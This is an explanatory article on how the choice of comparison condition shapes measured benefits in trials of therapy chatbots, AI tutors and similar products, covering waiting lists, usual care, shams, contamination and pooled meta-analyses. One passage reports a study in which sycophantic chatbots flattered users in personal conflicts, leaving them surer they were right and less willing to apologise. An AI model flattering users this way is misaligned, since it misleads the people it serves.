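# Choosing the comparison condition when measuring the benefits of AI tutors, therapy chatbots, companion robots and coding assistants

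## What a comparison condition does

A comparison condition is what people in a study get or do instead of using the product being tested. Researchers also call it the baseline, the comparator or the control. A study of whether a product works needs one because the measured benefit is the result with the product minus the result with something else. The same product can therefore have a different measured benefit for each comparison. A sleeping pill may have a large effect compared with a dummy pill and a small one compared with the best pill already on the market, and both figures can be correct.

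The benefit of an AI product sold as good for its users also depends on what those users would have done without it. A student without an AI tutor might have read the textbook, and someone with depression or anxiety who had no therapy chatbot might have waited for an appointment. A person without a companion robot might have watched television, and a programmer without a coding assistant might have searched the web.

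### What a trial estimates

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the product. Nobody can observe it, since a student who spends the spring with an AI tutor cannot also spend it without one. Researchers have to estimate it from other people, who may differ from the product's users. Students who choose to use a tutor could be keener than the rest, or further behind.

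A randomized controlled trial gets around this by assigning people by chance to two or more groups, called arms. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the guide to the standard checklist for reporting trials, gives several reasons for using chance. Random assignment tends to balance the arms on everything that might affect the outcome, including things nobody thought to measure, though small trials can still end up with unbalanced arms. It also lets statisticians calculate how often luck alone would produce a gap of a given size, and in some trials it makes it easier to hide who is getting which treatment.

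With random assignment, the comparison group's outcomes can be used to estimate how the treated group would have done under the one alternative the researchers chose. Even a large, careful trial that compares a tutor with no tutor estimates only the tutor's benefit over no tutor.

To compare results measured on different scales, researchers often report an effect size, d:

d = (average outcome in one arm − average outcome in the other) ÷ standard deviation

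The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread, and a d of 0.5 means that the two averages are half a standard deviation apart. Because d divides the gap between the averages by this spread, the same gap in points gives a bigger d among people with similar scores than in a mixed group, which is a reason for some caution when comparing d across trials.

A comparison also depends on who is counted. Suppose half the people assigned to a chatbot abandon it in the first week. If the analysts drop them, the chatbot arm contains only people who liked the chatbot, while the comparison arm still contains everyone, so random assignment no longer keeps the arms balanced. The usual remedy is intention to treat, which means analysing everyone in the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they used the product. This estimates the effect of offering the product. It is harder to do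 when people leave without a final measurement, as Hopewell and colleagues point out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends intention to treat as the primary analysis for AI trials in particular, since AI tools are freely available and people in the comparison arm may well use one. The same work offers a template for stating results that includes the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the outcome, the study period and the counterfactual, without which a claimed benefit is incomplete.

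### Why people improve without the product

Suppose a company gives its chatbot to 200 people with depression, and after eight weeks their symptom scores have fallen. Without a comparison arm, the company can't tell how much of the drop came from the chatbot and how much from other causes.

Many conditions improve over time without treatment. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 trials with 2,900 patients, each with a no-treatment arm, a placebo arm and an active-treatment arm. Most of the treatments were psychological or physical, such as cognitive behaviour therapy or acupuncture. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations, placebo patients by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01. So about 24% of the improvement in the treated arm would have happened anyway, placebo accounted for another 20%, and the treatment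 itself accounted for a bit more than half. For depression the spontaneous share was 35%, but that figure comes from three small trials with 42 untreated patients in total.

**Regression to the mean** is the tendency for extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. People seek help when they feel worse than usual, so on average they are likely to feel better later. Entry thresholds add to this. If a trial admits only people who score above a cut-off, some get in because measurement error raised their score, and that error will probably not repeat. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the higher the threshold, the larger this artificial improvement. The same applies to pupils whom a school picks for tutoring because of one bad test.

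In *Not just spontaneous remission*, Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026) built a simple model of fluctuating symptoms. Each patient has a usual symptom level, and the expected distance from it is multiplied by a constant factor every day. With a factor of 0.98, someone who signs up one standard deviation above their usual level can expect to be about 0.55 standard deviations above it after 30 days without treatment (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55).

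The team then compared the scores of 8,744 patients of a Swedish online therapy clinic at sign-up and on the first day of treatment. Depression fell by d = 0.38 and insomnia by d = 0.58 before any therapy. The length of the wait explained only about 19% of the fall in depression and 8% of the fall in insomnia, where the model implied at least 60%. Most of the drop must come from something quicker, perhaps measurement error, relief at having been assessed, or a tendency to report symptoms more strongly when asking for help. The data cannot separate these explanations. Social anxiety did not fall on one of the two questionnaires, so the size of the drop also depends on the questionnaire used. Anyone who measures a therapy chatbot's effect from the sign-up score risks crediting the chatbot with this drop.

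**Being measured.** People may change their behaviour because they are being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. This effect is probably small. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) was prompted by a trial of flu-vaccination posters in French waiting rooms. The posters made no difference, but vaccination rose by about 3% in both groups while coverage in the district fell. Across the 15 studies the paper reviews, the overall odds ratio was 1.41, where 1 would mean no effect. In the six randomized studies it was 1.08, with a confidence interval that includes 1. A meta-analysis cited in *Does involvement in a cohort study improve health and affect health inequalities?* found that answering questions alone had an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which publication bias may have inflated.

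**Attention and expectancy.** Expectancy is the effect on outcomes of a person's belief that what they are getting will help. Attention from a kind clinician, or from a program that replies at once and remembers the user's name, may help too. These effects can make up a large part of the total improvement. Chen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of osteoarthritis trials that attributes 75% of the reduction in pain to contextual effects like these. They also describe an "efficacy paradox", in which a treatment can barely beat its placebo in trials while patients who take it get much better, because they also benefit from the context.

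**Extra practice time** matters most for tutors. If pupils with an AI tutor do an additional hour of mathematics a week, they may learn more just because of the extra hour. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends logging active time and reporting results both with and without an adjustment for it. Neither figure is the single correct one, because getting children to practise more is a real benefit, but a good workbook might achieve it as well.

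### The gap as a sum of parts

Nikolakopoulou, Chaimani and colleagues (2023), in *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?*, write this down formally. Let *f* stand for non-specific effects such as time and being observed, π for the placebo effect, and μ for the treatment's own effect. Leaving out random error, the average change in each arm is:

- treated arm: μ + π + *f*
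- placebo arm: π + *f*
- untreated arm: *f*

The difference in outcomes between the treated and placebo groups is μ, the effect of the treatment itself. The difference between the placebo and untreated groups is π, the placebo effect. The difference between the treated and untreated groups is μ + π, which is larger but is a less specific measure of the treatment itself. In general, the difference between two groups is the sum of the effects they don't share, because the shared effects cancel out.

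The choice of comparison condition makes a big difference to the measured benefit in real trials. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues applied their method to 123 trials of psychotherapy for depression, with 12,596 participants. They counted a patient as responding if symptoms fell by at least half. The odds of responding were 4.59 times as high with cognitive behaviour therapy as on a waiting list, but only 1.70 times as high as on a placebo pill.

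The shared parts cancel only if two assumptions hold. The first is that they are equal in both arms. If people can tell which arm they are in, their expectations may differ, and treated minus placebo becomes μ + (π in the treated arm − π in the placebo arm). This is a persistent problem for AI products, because people can easily tell whether they are talking to a chatbot.

The second assumption is that the parts add up. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, tested this by giving 46 healthy volunteers painful injections in the jaw, with or without a painkiller, and varying what the volunteers were told. The painkiller given secretly reduced pain by 4,653 units (an area under the pain curve), and a placebo that volunteers believed in reduced it by 1,626. These add up to 6,279, but the painkiller given openly reduced pain by only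 5,455. Subtracting the placebo effect from the open result, as an ordinary trial in effect does, would understate the drug's effect by about 18%. The result only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.049), and the same comparison for peak pain did not, so the 18% is more a warning than a correction factor, and adding the parts is still a useful approximation.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical six-arm trial of a therapy chatbot, symptom scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and fall by 5 points in the chatbot arm.

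| Comparison arm | Fall in that arm | Chatbot's advantage | d | What the advantage consists of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | Everything except time, regression to the mean and being measured |
| Usual online help | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | What the chatbot adds to help people already find |
| Sham app | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | The app's exercises and its AI |
| Same app without AI | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | The AI |
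| Human therapist | 6 | −1 | −0.2 | What a therapist offers that the chatbot lacks, as a deficit |

The sham app looks like the product but lacks the part that is supposed to help. If it matches the chatbot on attention and expectancy, the chatbot group's 5-point change splits into 2 points that would have happened anyway, 2 from attention and expectancy, 0.5 from the exercises and 0.5 from the AI. With no comparison arm, the company could report a before-and-after change of 5 ÷ 5 = 1.0.

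All of these figures are true. A seller could advertise 0.6, a sceptic could answer that the AI adds 0.1, and a clinic that already employs therapists would care most about −0.2.

Smaller effects also require larger trials. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 ÷ d² people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d. That is roughly 45 per arm for a comparison with nothing, 400 with the sham and 1,600 with the same app without AI.

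### Eleven kinds of control

Published trials rarely label their arms this clearly. Goldberg, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials*, complain that "treatment as usual" can mean anything from a list of referrals to a course of drugs and psychotherapy. They propose a typology for trials of health apps and text-message programs that sorts controls on five dimensions:

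- whether the control is supposed to be therapeutic
- how intensive it is
- whether its intensity matches the product's
- whether participants are kept unaware of their assignment in a way that makes expectancy match
- whether both arms receive it

The 11 types fall into five classes of comparison strength, from V (weakest) to I (strongest). The examples below list the comparison arm first.

| Type of control | Example | What a gap can show | Class |
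|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Waiting list vs virtual-reality app | Effect beyond time and regression to the mean | V |
| Minimal placebo | List-making app vs meditation app | Effect beyond some attention and expectancy | IV |
| Active placebo | Attention-training app vs app for correcting biased attention | Effect beyond attention and expectancy | III |
| Minimal usual practice | HIV education and mood texts vs the same plus personal reminders | Effect on top of minimal care | IV |
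| Active usual practice | Antidepressants vs antidepressants plus therapy app | Effect on top of real treatment | III |
| Minimal active app | Educational app vs problem-solving therapy app | Effect over a weak app | III |
| Dismantling design | Mindfulness app without acceptance training vs the full app | Effect of the removed component | I, for the component |
| Additive design | Weight-loss program vs the same plus an app for preventing lapses | Effect of the added component | I, for the component |
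| Comparable app | Cognitive-control app vs problem-solving therapy app | Effect relative to a similarly intensive app | I |
| Other active help outside apps | Weekend retreat vs mindfulness app | Standing relative to established help | II |
| Frontline treatment outside apps | Clinician-guided online therapy vs self-guided | Standing relative to a leading treatment | I |

A trial that compares an app with and without its AI provides Class I evidence about what the AI adds, but it doesn't show whether the app as a whole helps anyone.

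The boundaries are fuzzy, as Goldberg and colleagues admit. A mood-tracking app could reasonably fit four of the 11 types, and an active placebo that participants find unconvincing belongs in a weaker class. Goldberg and colleagues expect effect sizes to shrink from Class V to Class I but had not tested this across the literature. They say that anyone who finds 11 types too many should at least distinguish controls that are meant to be therapeutic from those that are not.

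No single control is right for every study at every stage. A no-treatment arm can be sensible for an early test, when the sample is small and the question is whether there is any effect at all. Stronger comparisons make more sense later. A no-treatment arm can also raise an ethical problem, since it may mean withholding help that is known to work.

### When the sign changes

A comparison can be strong in this sense and still be wrong for a particular question. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that no counterfactual is intrinsically more correct than the others, because each serves a different goal. But if the goal is to learn what chatbot use does to people and society, the correct counterfactual is whatever those people would otherwise have been doing. He adds that the choice of counterfactual can change the sign of an effect as well as its size.

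Tappin's main example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. A study in *Science* found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were right, and less willing to apologise, than people who used a non-sycophantic one. In one experiment, though, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's conduct as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The study also found that chatbots affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, but those humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Many people would take such a conflict to a spouse or a friend, who might flatter them more than the chatbot does. If so, the chatbot would look harmless or even helpful by comparison. Tappin does not claim to know whether this is so, but the example shows that a different comparison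 could reverse the result.

There is more evidence on public knowledge. In two experiments, people who explored crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT had more accurate beliefs afterward than people who looked nothing up, and about as accurate as people who searched the internet. Other researchers compared chatbots with material written by scientific experts and found mixed results, with chatbot users less accurate in some cases. The measured effect does seem to change from positive to negative depending on the comparison, but the evidence comes from different studies on different topics, mostly with older versions of ChatGPT.

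To use the counterfactual Tappin prefers, researchers need to know what chatbots replace, and there is little evidence on that. Digital records miss what people do offline, and people's reports of their own habits are unreliable. The alternatives also change as more people use chatbots. For example, the friend someone would have phoned may be less available because they are using a chatbot too.

Leaving the baseline unspecified has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative systems that cause significant harm by leading people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies the baseline for "otherwise", which might be no AI at all, a different version of the same system, or the other sources a person could have consulted.

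## No treatment, waiting lists and usual practice

In the cheapest comparison, researchers offer the product to half of their volunteers, give the other half nothing, and measure everyone again some weeks later. Volunteers may be reluctant to join a study that could leave them with nothing, so many trials use a waiting list, promising the comparison arm the product once the study ends. In a usual-practice arm, people carry on with whatever care, teaching or tools they already had. These comparisons are passive, meaning the trial itself adds nothing to them.

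### What a passive comparison removes

Comparing a product's users with an untreated group removes the effects of anything both groups share, such as the passage of time, regression to the mean and being measured. The remaining difference includes the effects of everything the users got and the others didn't. Suppose an app reminds people every evening to write about their mood, and they feel better after a month. The AI's replies may have helped, but so may the sense that somebody was looking after them, the expectation of improving, or spending ten minutes writing instead of brooding. A paper diary might have helped them just as much.

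A passive comparison shows whether people who are offered the product do better than people who are not. For someone who would otherwise get no help, the source of the benefit may not matter much.

### Whether waiting holds people back

A waiting list may leave people worse off than no treatment. Someone who expects a therapy app in eight weeks might put off seeing a doctor or making changes they would otherwise have made on their own. They may also be disappointed at having to wait and describe their symptoms as worse. Psychologists call harm from negative expectations a nocebo effect.

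In the notation of the previous section, an untreated arm improves by *f*. If waiting reduces people's improvement by *w*, the waiting-list arm improves by only *f* − *w*, and the difference between the product arm and the waiting-list arm becomes μ + π + *w*. The product's measured benefit then includes *w*, which the product did not cause.

The psychotherapy trials that Nikolakopoulou and colleagues pooled give some indirect evidence of such a harm. Their odds ratios for cognitive behaviour therapy were 4.59 against a waiting list and 1.70 against a placebo pill. Dividing the first by the second implies that the odds of responding were about 2.7 times as high on a placebo pill as on a waiting list. Multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by √3/π, a standard conversion, gives a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations. Krogsbøll and colleagues found a gap of only 0.20 between placebo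 and no treatment. Part of the difference between these two gaps could be *w*.

The difference could also have another cause, since the two sets of trials covered different conditions and treatments, and placebos may work better in depression. People on waiting lists do improve, as the trials below show, and some pooled results for chatbots show smaller effects against waiting lists than against books, the opposite of what we would expect if waiting lists inflated effects. To measure *w* directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a waiting list or to no treatment with no promise of it later, and follow both groups. Until then, the possible harm from waiting is a reason to suspect that waiting-list results are somewhat inflated, but it doesn't show how much to correct them.

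### Therabot against a waiting list

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built on a large language model and trained further on mental health dialogues chosen by experts. They tested it on 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

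The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Staff read the chatbot's messages after it had sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as talk of suicide, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response. According to Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health (CTBH), 95% of the Therabot arm used the chatbot, for an average of about six hours in total. Users rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist.

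Most of the results below come from *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial published on The Mental Elf, a mental health research blog. Depression scores come from the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale from 0 to 27. The effect sizes for depression are calculated here from the average changes and their standard deviations.

| Result | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
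|---|---|---|
| Fall in depression score, Therabot | 6.13 | 7.93 |
| Fall in depression score, waiting list | 2.63 | 4.22 |
| Therabot's advantage in points | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| d, depression | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| d, anxiety | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| d, weight concerns | 0.82 | 0.63 |

These are big effects for four weeks with an app, though the confidence intervals are wide (0.38 to 1.30 for anxiety at four weeks). Depression also fell in the waiting-list arm. After eight weeks, the fall was 53% as large as Therabot's and not far below the 5 points that the researchers treated as a clinically meaningful change. Between the fourth and eighth weeks, Therabot users improved by another 1.80 points and people on the waiting list by 1.59, so nearly all of the second month's improvement occurred in both arms.

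The size of d also depends on which standard deviation goes into it. The figures for depression divide by the spread of people's *changes*, which was about 6 points. Many trials divide by the spread of *scores* at a single moment. If scores have a standard deviation *s* both before and after, and the two correlate at *r*, then:

standard deviation of change = *s* × √(2(1 − *r*))

The two methods agree only when *r* is 0.5. The same 3.50 points would give a d of about 0.45 if *r* were 0.7, and about 0.68 if *r* were 0.3. So part of the difference between Therabot's effect sizes and those of another trial may come from how they were calculated. When both trials use the same questionnaire, it is safer to compare differences in points.

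Some of the usual problems with passive comparisons were less of a concern here. Only seven people dropped out over the eight weeks, and the researchers planned equal contact with both arms so that staff attention would not favour Therabot. But participants knew which arm they were in and rated their own symptoms. About 27% were already in some form of treatment, including 17 people who had both medication and psychotherapy, so the comparison was a waiting list plus whatever care people already had.

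After Dartmouth publicised the trial in *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) and the press covered it, the psychologist Linda Michaels, who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, wrote a letter of protest, published by MindSite News as *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*. She objected that the developer had run the trial and that the comparison group did nothing. She argued that talking about one's problems usually helps, even if the listener is a friend, a pet or a journal. The trial cannot test this, because it had no arm in which people talked to anything else. CTBH's summary likewise recommends an active control and a comparison with an equal amount of in-person therapy. Her point about the developer casts less doubt on the results, since random assignment limits how far a hopeful researcher can bias them, but developers still choose the comparison.

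A waiting list is a reasonable comparison for patients who would otherwise get no treatment. The Mental Elf cites the head of a British mental health trust, who told the BBC that waits for psychological therapy now exceed a year. The Therabot trial supports offering the chatbot to these patients more than it supports any claim about its conversation.

### Longer waits and healthier people

Most chatbot trials last only weeks, and an effect that comes from novelty or hope might fade after that. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, used a six-month waiting list. They recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress and gave half of them Mindsurf, an app with an AI chatbot, a mood diary and guided exercises based on cognitive behaviour therapy. The other half got access after the six months.

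Mental health improved by 0.29 standard deviations more in the app arm than on the waiting list, averaged over surveys at one, two and six months. In the app arm, 50% of participants had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% on the waiting list, and 34% had at least moderate anxiety, compared with 43%. Severe symptoms were also less common in the app arm. Economists and mental health experts surveyed by the team had predicted an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations at three weeks, less than half of what the trial found at one month.

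Women who like an app, or who want to please the researchers, might exaggerate their improvement. Angelucci and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They told a random subset of participants what the researchers hoped to find, and this did not increase the measured effects. Effects were also no larger among women who seemed most inclined to give socially approved answers. The app improved sleep duration, which was calculated from bedtimes and waking times and is harder to fake than a mood rating. These checks make it unlikely that the women were merely trying to please the researchers. They don't rule out expectancy, because believing in the app could make a woman truly feel better, and she would then be reporting honestly.

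The pattern of use is also hard to interpret. In the first week 82% of the app arm used Mindsurf, but by six months fewer than 10% did, and the average woman spent about four hours on it in total. Yet the effect at six months was still 0.25. In a second experiment, extending some women's access from three months to six raised use by 39% but produced no further benefit. Angelucci and colleagues think that users picked up habits early, such as sleep routines and breathing exercises, and no longer needed the app. Women in the app arm did practise these habits more. But a booklet describing the same habits might have had a similar effect, and a comparison with only a waiting list cannot rule that out.

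Some women on the waiting list also received care. About 31% of participants had seen a therapist in the year before the trial, and women in the app arm became 35% more likely than those on the waiting list to have had a session in the past month. Part of the app's benefit may therefore have come from human therapists, though the researchers calculate that this part was less than half.

Angelucci and colleagues compare their results with Therabot's. They put Therabot's effect at 1.5 points on the PHQ-9, similar to the 1.5 to 1.6 points they found on a nearly identical scale. But the average changes in the Therabot trial's two groups differ by 3.5 points at four weeks, so the two products appear similarly effective only by the lower estimate. The Mexican sample was about nine times as large as Therabot's, which makes its estimate more precise.

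A waiting list can also serve as the comparison for people who aren't ill. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), Cachia, Zhao and colleagues tested Flourish, a well-being app that uses generative AI. According to the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025), they assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to the app or to a waiting list for six weeks. Two of the researchers work at Flourish Science, the company behind the app. Few students without a diagnosis would be in treatment, so doing nothing may be close to what they would have done anyway. But they would still have had friends, sport and other apps, and the trial didn't assign anyone to those.

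### Usual practice is a real activity

In a school, usual practice means the lessons, homework and software that pupils already have, as in the trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. In a clinic, it can mean a course of therapy. It is harder to show that a product has a benefit over a comparison like that, because the comparison group is getting something that works.

Patients in a waiting-list group can receive treatment during a trial, as they did in a trial of Wysa, a mental health chatbot. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) recruited patients who were waiting for the National Health Service's talking therapies in London, referred by a doctor or by themselves. Two in three also got Wysa. Meinert and colleagues call the other group a waitlist control, but patients in both arms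 started therapy during the 12-week trial and had nearly six sessions on average, so in practice the trial compared therapy plus Wysa with therapy alone.

Depression scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and by 2.59 without it. Anxiety scores fell by 2.32 points with Wysa and by 3.71 without. After adjustment for baseline scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in depression ran from 2.8 points in Wysa's favour to 3.4 points against it. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 2 points would matter clinically, so the data are compatible with either a clinically important benefit or a clinically important harm.

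The interval is so wide because the trial was much smaller than planned. The team aimed for 480 patients and screened 2,161, but many were ineligible or had already been seen by a therapist, and others declined. Only 76 entered the trial, and 46 completed it. The final analysis left out everyone with missing data, so it was not a full intention-to-treat analysis. Of the 30 people remaining in the Wysa arm, 12 never used the app, and all four patients who gave interviews complained that its conversation was limited. This version of Wysa drew on a fixed library of content, which is safer than free generation but more repetitive.

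The choice of comparison is surely part of why Therabot showed a benefit and Wysa did not, but the trials also differed in other ways. Therabot generates its own replies, nearly everybody in its arm used it, and the Wysa trial excluded people with more severe symptoms. The two comparison arms improved by almost the same amount, 2.63 points in four weeks on Therabot's waiting list and 2.59 points in 12 weeks with real therapy in the Wysa trial. This similarity is weak evidence about the effect of therapy, because differences in severity and timing between the two groups could hide a large benefit.

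For people who look for help online, usual practice may be a search engine and some videos. Kaveladze, Schueller and Mohr (2026) used this as a comparison condition in *Popular Online Content as a Treatment-as-Usual Control in Digital Mental Health Intervention*. They analysed two trials from 2023, in which each activity took 10 to 20 minutes.

The larger trial had 916 participants with raised levels of depression or anxiety. Some did a single online session that encouraged them to take up helpful activities, a standard method for treating depression. Others searched the web for content that helped them and saved the links. The rest browsed a library of 120 videos, articles, infographics and other items, half of them suggested by online support communities and students. In the smaller trial, 431 lonely adults got a single session on loneliness, a version of the library, or a program that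 matched the session's structure but only encouraged them to share their feelings.

Over eight weeks, distress fell by d = 0.40 in the larger trial and loneliness by d = 0.53 in the smaller one, while the differences between activities were all below 0.15. Browsing may help as much as a researcher's program does, or it may be that none of the activities helped and people would have improved anyway. An untreated arm would have helped distinguish these explanations, even though it is a weak comparison on its own, but neither trial had one. Both trials were also too small to detect slight differences reliably.

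The trials are more informative about whether usual practice is workable as a comparison. When people had to search for themselves, 26% dropped out during the task, against 10% with the library and 5% with the single session. Participants found the library about as credible as the single session in the larger trial, but less credible than the session on loneliness in the smaller one. Kaveladze and colleagues call the library an *enhanced* version of usual practice because it removes the variation in what people find. It also keeps more people in the arm, but it is a little less like usual practice, since people at home don't have a researcher choosing their videos.

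Neither trial had a chatbot in its usual-practice arm, because both date from 2023. Kaveladze and colleagues say chatbots now belong there, because many people use them for emotional support.

### When the comparison arm uses AI too

Once people in the comparison arm can open a free chatbot, some of them will. Trialists call this contamination. Its effect on the result is easy to work out under simple assumptions. Let *B* be the average outcome without AI and *E* the gain from using it. If a share *p* of the treated arm uses AI and a share *q* of the comparison arm does too, the averages are *B* + *pE* and *B* + *qE*. Subtracting gives:

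observed effect = (*p* − *q*) × *E*

If 90% of the treated arm and 40% of the comparison arm use AI, a true effect of 0.30 appears as 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, the trial would need about 710 people per arm to detect 0.15, compared with 180 to detect 0.30. People who are offered the product but don't use it dilute the result in the same way. Of the Wysa patients in the final analysis, 60% used the app, so a true effect of 0.30 would have appeared as 0.18 even if nobody else had used a chatbot.

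Researchers can divide the observed effect by *p* − *q* to estimate the effect on people who use the product. Angelucci and colleagues made an estimate of this kind for Mindsurf. About 87% of the women in the app arm downloaded it, and women on the waiting list had no access to it, so the effect on women who downloaded it is roughly 0.29 ÷ 0.87 = 0.33.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Being assigned to an arm changes outcomes only by changing who uses AI. Disappointment at being on a waiting list would break this.
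- Use is all or nothing. In reality one person may send a single message and another a thousand.
- The gain is the same for everyone. If it isn't, dividing by *p* − *q* gives the average gain for people who use AI only because the trial offered it. Enthusiasts who would use it in either arm cancel out.
- AI in the comparison arm works as well as the tested product.

The last assumption is the most doubtful one for therapy and tutoring, where the tested product usually has special training and the chatbot used in the comparison arm is a general one. If the general chatbot has its own gain *G*, the observed effect is *pE* − *qG*. When *G* is half of *E*, the example above gives 0.27 − 0.06 = 0.21. If the general chatbot does harm and *G* is −0.10, the observed effect is 0.31, so contamination makes the product look slightly better than it is.

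Whether contamination is an error depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know how AI affects people should correct for it, but a health service that wants to know what it would gain by offering a chatbot today should not, because the people it serves also have free chatbots. On the figures above, the gain from the offer is 0.15. That figure could be out of date in a year if *q* goes up.

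### Pooled effects by type of comparison

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials. Reviewers often group the trials by the kind of comparison each trial used and pool each group separately. If stronger comparisons shrink the measured benefit, the effects should be largest against waiting lists and smallest against real care.

In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress and Promoting Health*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots reduced mental distress by 0.35 standard deviations across 21 trials with adolescents and young adults. The effect was larger in trials that compared chatbots with passive conditions, such as waiting lists, or with information, such as e-books, than in trials with active controls, where it was not statistically significant. The difference between these groups of trials was significant (P = 0.02).

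Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, got a stranger result. They pooled ten trials with 1,301 adults and found an effect of 0.40 on depression and almost none on anxiety (0.03). For depression, the effect was more than twice as large against books as against waiting lists:

| Comparison | Trials | People | Effect on depression, d (95% interval) | Participants |
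|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book or e-book | 5 | 312 | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.76) | Mostly students and other young people; one trial of adults with panic symptoms |
| Waiting list | 3 | 814 | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) | Adults in Malawi and in China; adults with a bowel disorder in the US |
| Conventional care | 2 | 175 | 0.09 (−0.21 to 0.39) | New mothers in the US; workers in Italy |

Reading a self-help book is unlikely to be worse for people than waiting. More likely, the book trials differed from the others in several ways at once. In four of the five, the average age was under 27, and Yuan and colleagues found larger effects in younger people generally (0.58 against 0.17). Age and type of comparison overlap so much here that the data can't separate their effects. The book trials were also small, with 41 to 84 people each, and small trials that find nothing are less likely to be published. A statistical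 check suggested that the smaller trials had larger effects, though such a check is not very reliable with ten trials. One trial in Malawi supplied 60% of the people in the waiting-list group and found an effect of only 0.07, for reasons that may have nothing to do with waiting.

When Yuan and colleagues left out the trials that compared chatbots with books, the effect on depression was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Much of the evidence that these chatbots relieve depression therefore comes from comparisons with books, mostly among students. Eight of the ten trials tested chatbots that select stored responses, an older technology than Therabot's.

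Reviews classify usual care differently. Feng and colleagues count it as an *active* control, while Yuan and colleagues give it a category of its own, but both find little or no measurable benefit over it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social-Media-Based Mental Health Interventions*, reviewed 17 trials of a different product, mental health programs that run through apps such as WhatsApp and WeChat. They expected larger effects against more passive comparisons, but found larger effects against care as usual than against waiting lists. Their "care as usual" includes every comparison other than a waiting list.

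These reviews cannot settle which comparison yields the larger effect. Each trial decided at random who got the chatbot, but researchers chose the comparison, along with the country, age group, study length and chatbot. A difference between two groups of trials could come from any of those choices. The figures from Nikolakopoulou and colleagues in the discussion of waiting lists have a milder version of this problem, because their method also has to assume that trials with different comparisons are otherwise alike.

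A trial that compares a chatbot directly with a book avoids this problem. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports one such trial, which compared a generative AI therapy tool with digital workbooks of fixed exercises. People used the AI tool more, but their anxiety and depression did not improve significantly more than with the workbooks. By contrast, the pooled effect against books was 0.53. To find out whether books are a weaker comparison than waiting lists, researchers would need to randomly assign people from the same pool to a chatbot, a book or a waiting list, and follow all three groups for the same length of time.

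## Active controls that match time, attention and expectation

A self-help book gives people in the comparison arm something to do, but it doesn't send reminders or reply to messages. An active control is a real activity that matches the product more closely in time, attention and credibility. If the match is good, the two arms differ mainly in the part of the product under test. A sham is one kind of active control, and researchers who test health software often call it a digital placebo.

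Software complicates the sum from the first section, in which a treated person improves by μ + π + *f*. Just using a program can help, for instance because people keep a record of their mood, as Bos, Preller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham*. Call this engagement effect *e*. An ideal control would supply *e*, π and *f* in full and none of μ. A real one may supply a different amount of engagement (*e*′) and of placebo effect (π′), and it may accidentally keep some share λ of the ingredient's effect:

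- product arm: μ + *e* + π + *f*
- control arm: λμ + *e*′ + π′ + *f*

Subtracting gives:

measured benefit = (1 − λ)μ + (*e* − *e*′) + (π − π′)

Suppose the ingredient being tested improves outcomes by 0.2 standard deviations. If the control is a leaflet that inspires less engagement and hope, and that difference adds 0.3, the measured benefit is 0.5. It would be 0.3 even if the ingredient did nothing. If the control is a sham that keeps half of the ingredient's effect, the measured benefit is 0.1, and detecting it would take four times as many people as detecting the true effect. A control can have both flaws, and the errors can cancel out, so a plausible figure doesn't prove that the control was good.

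### Building the control

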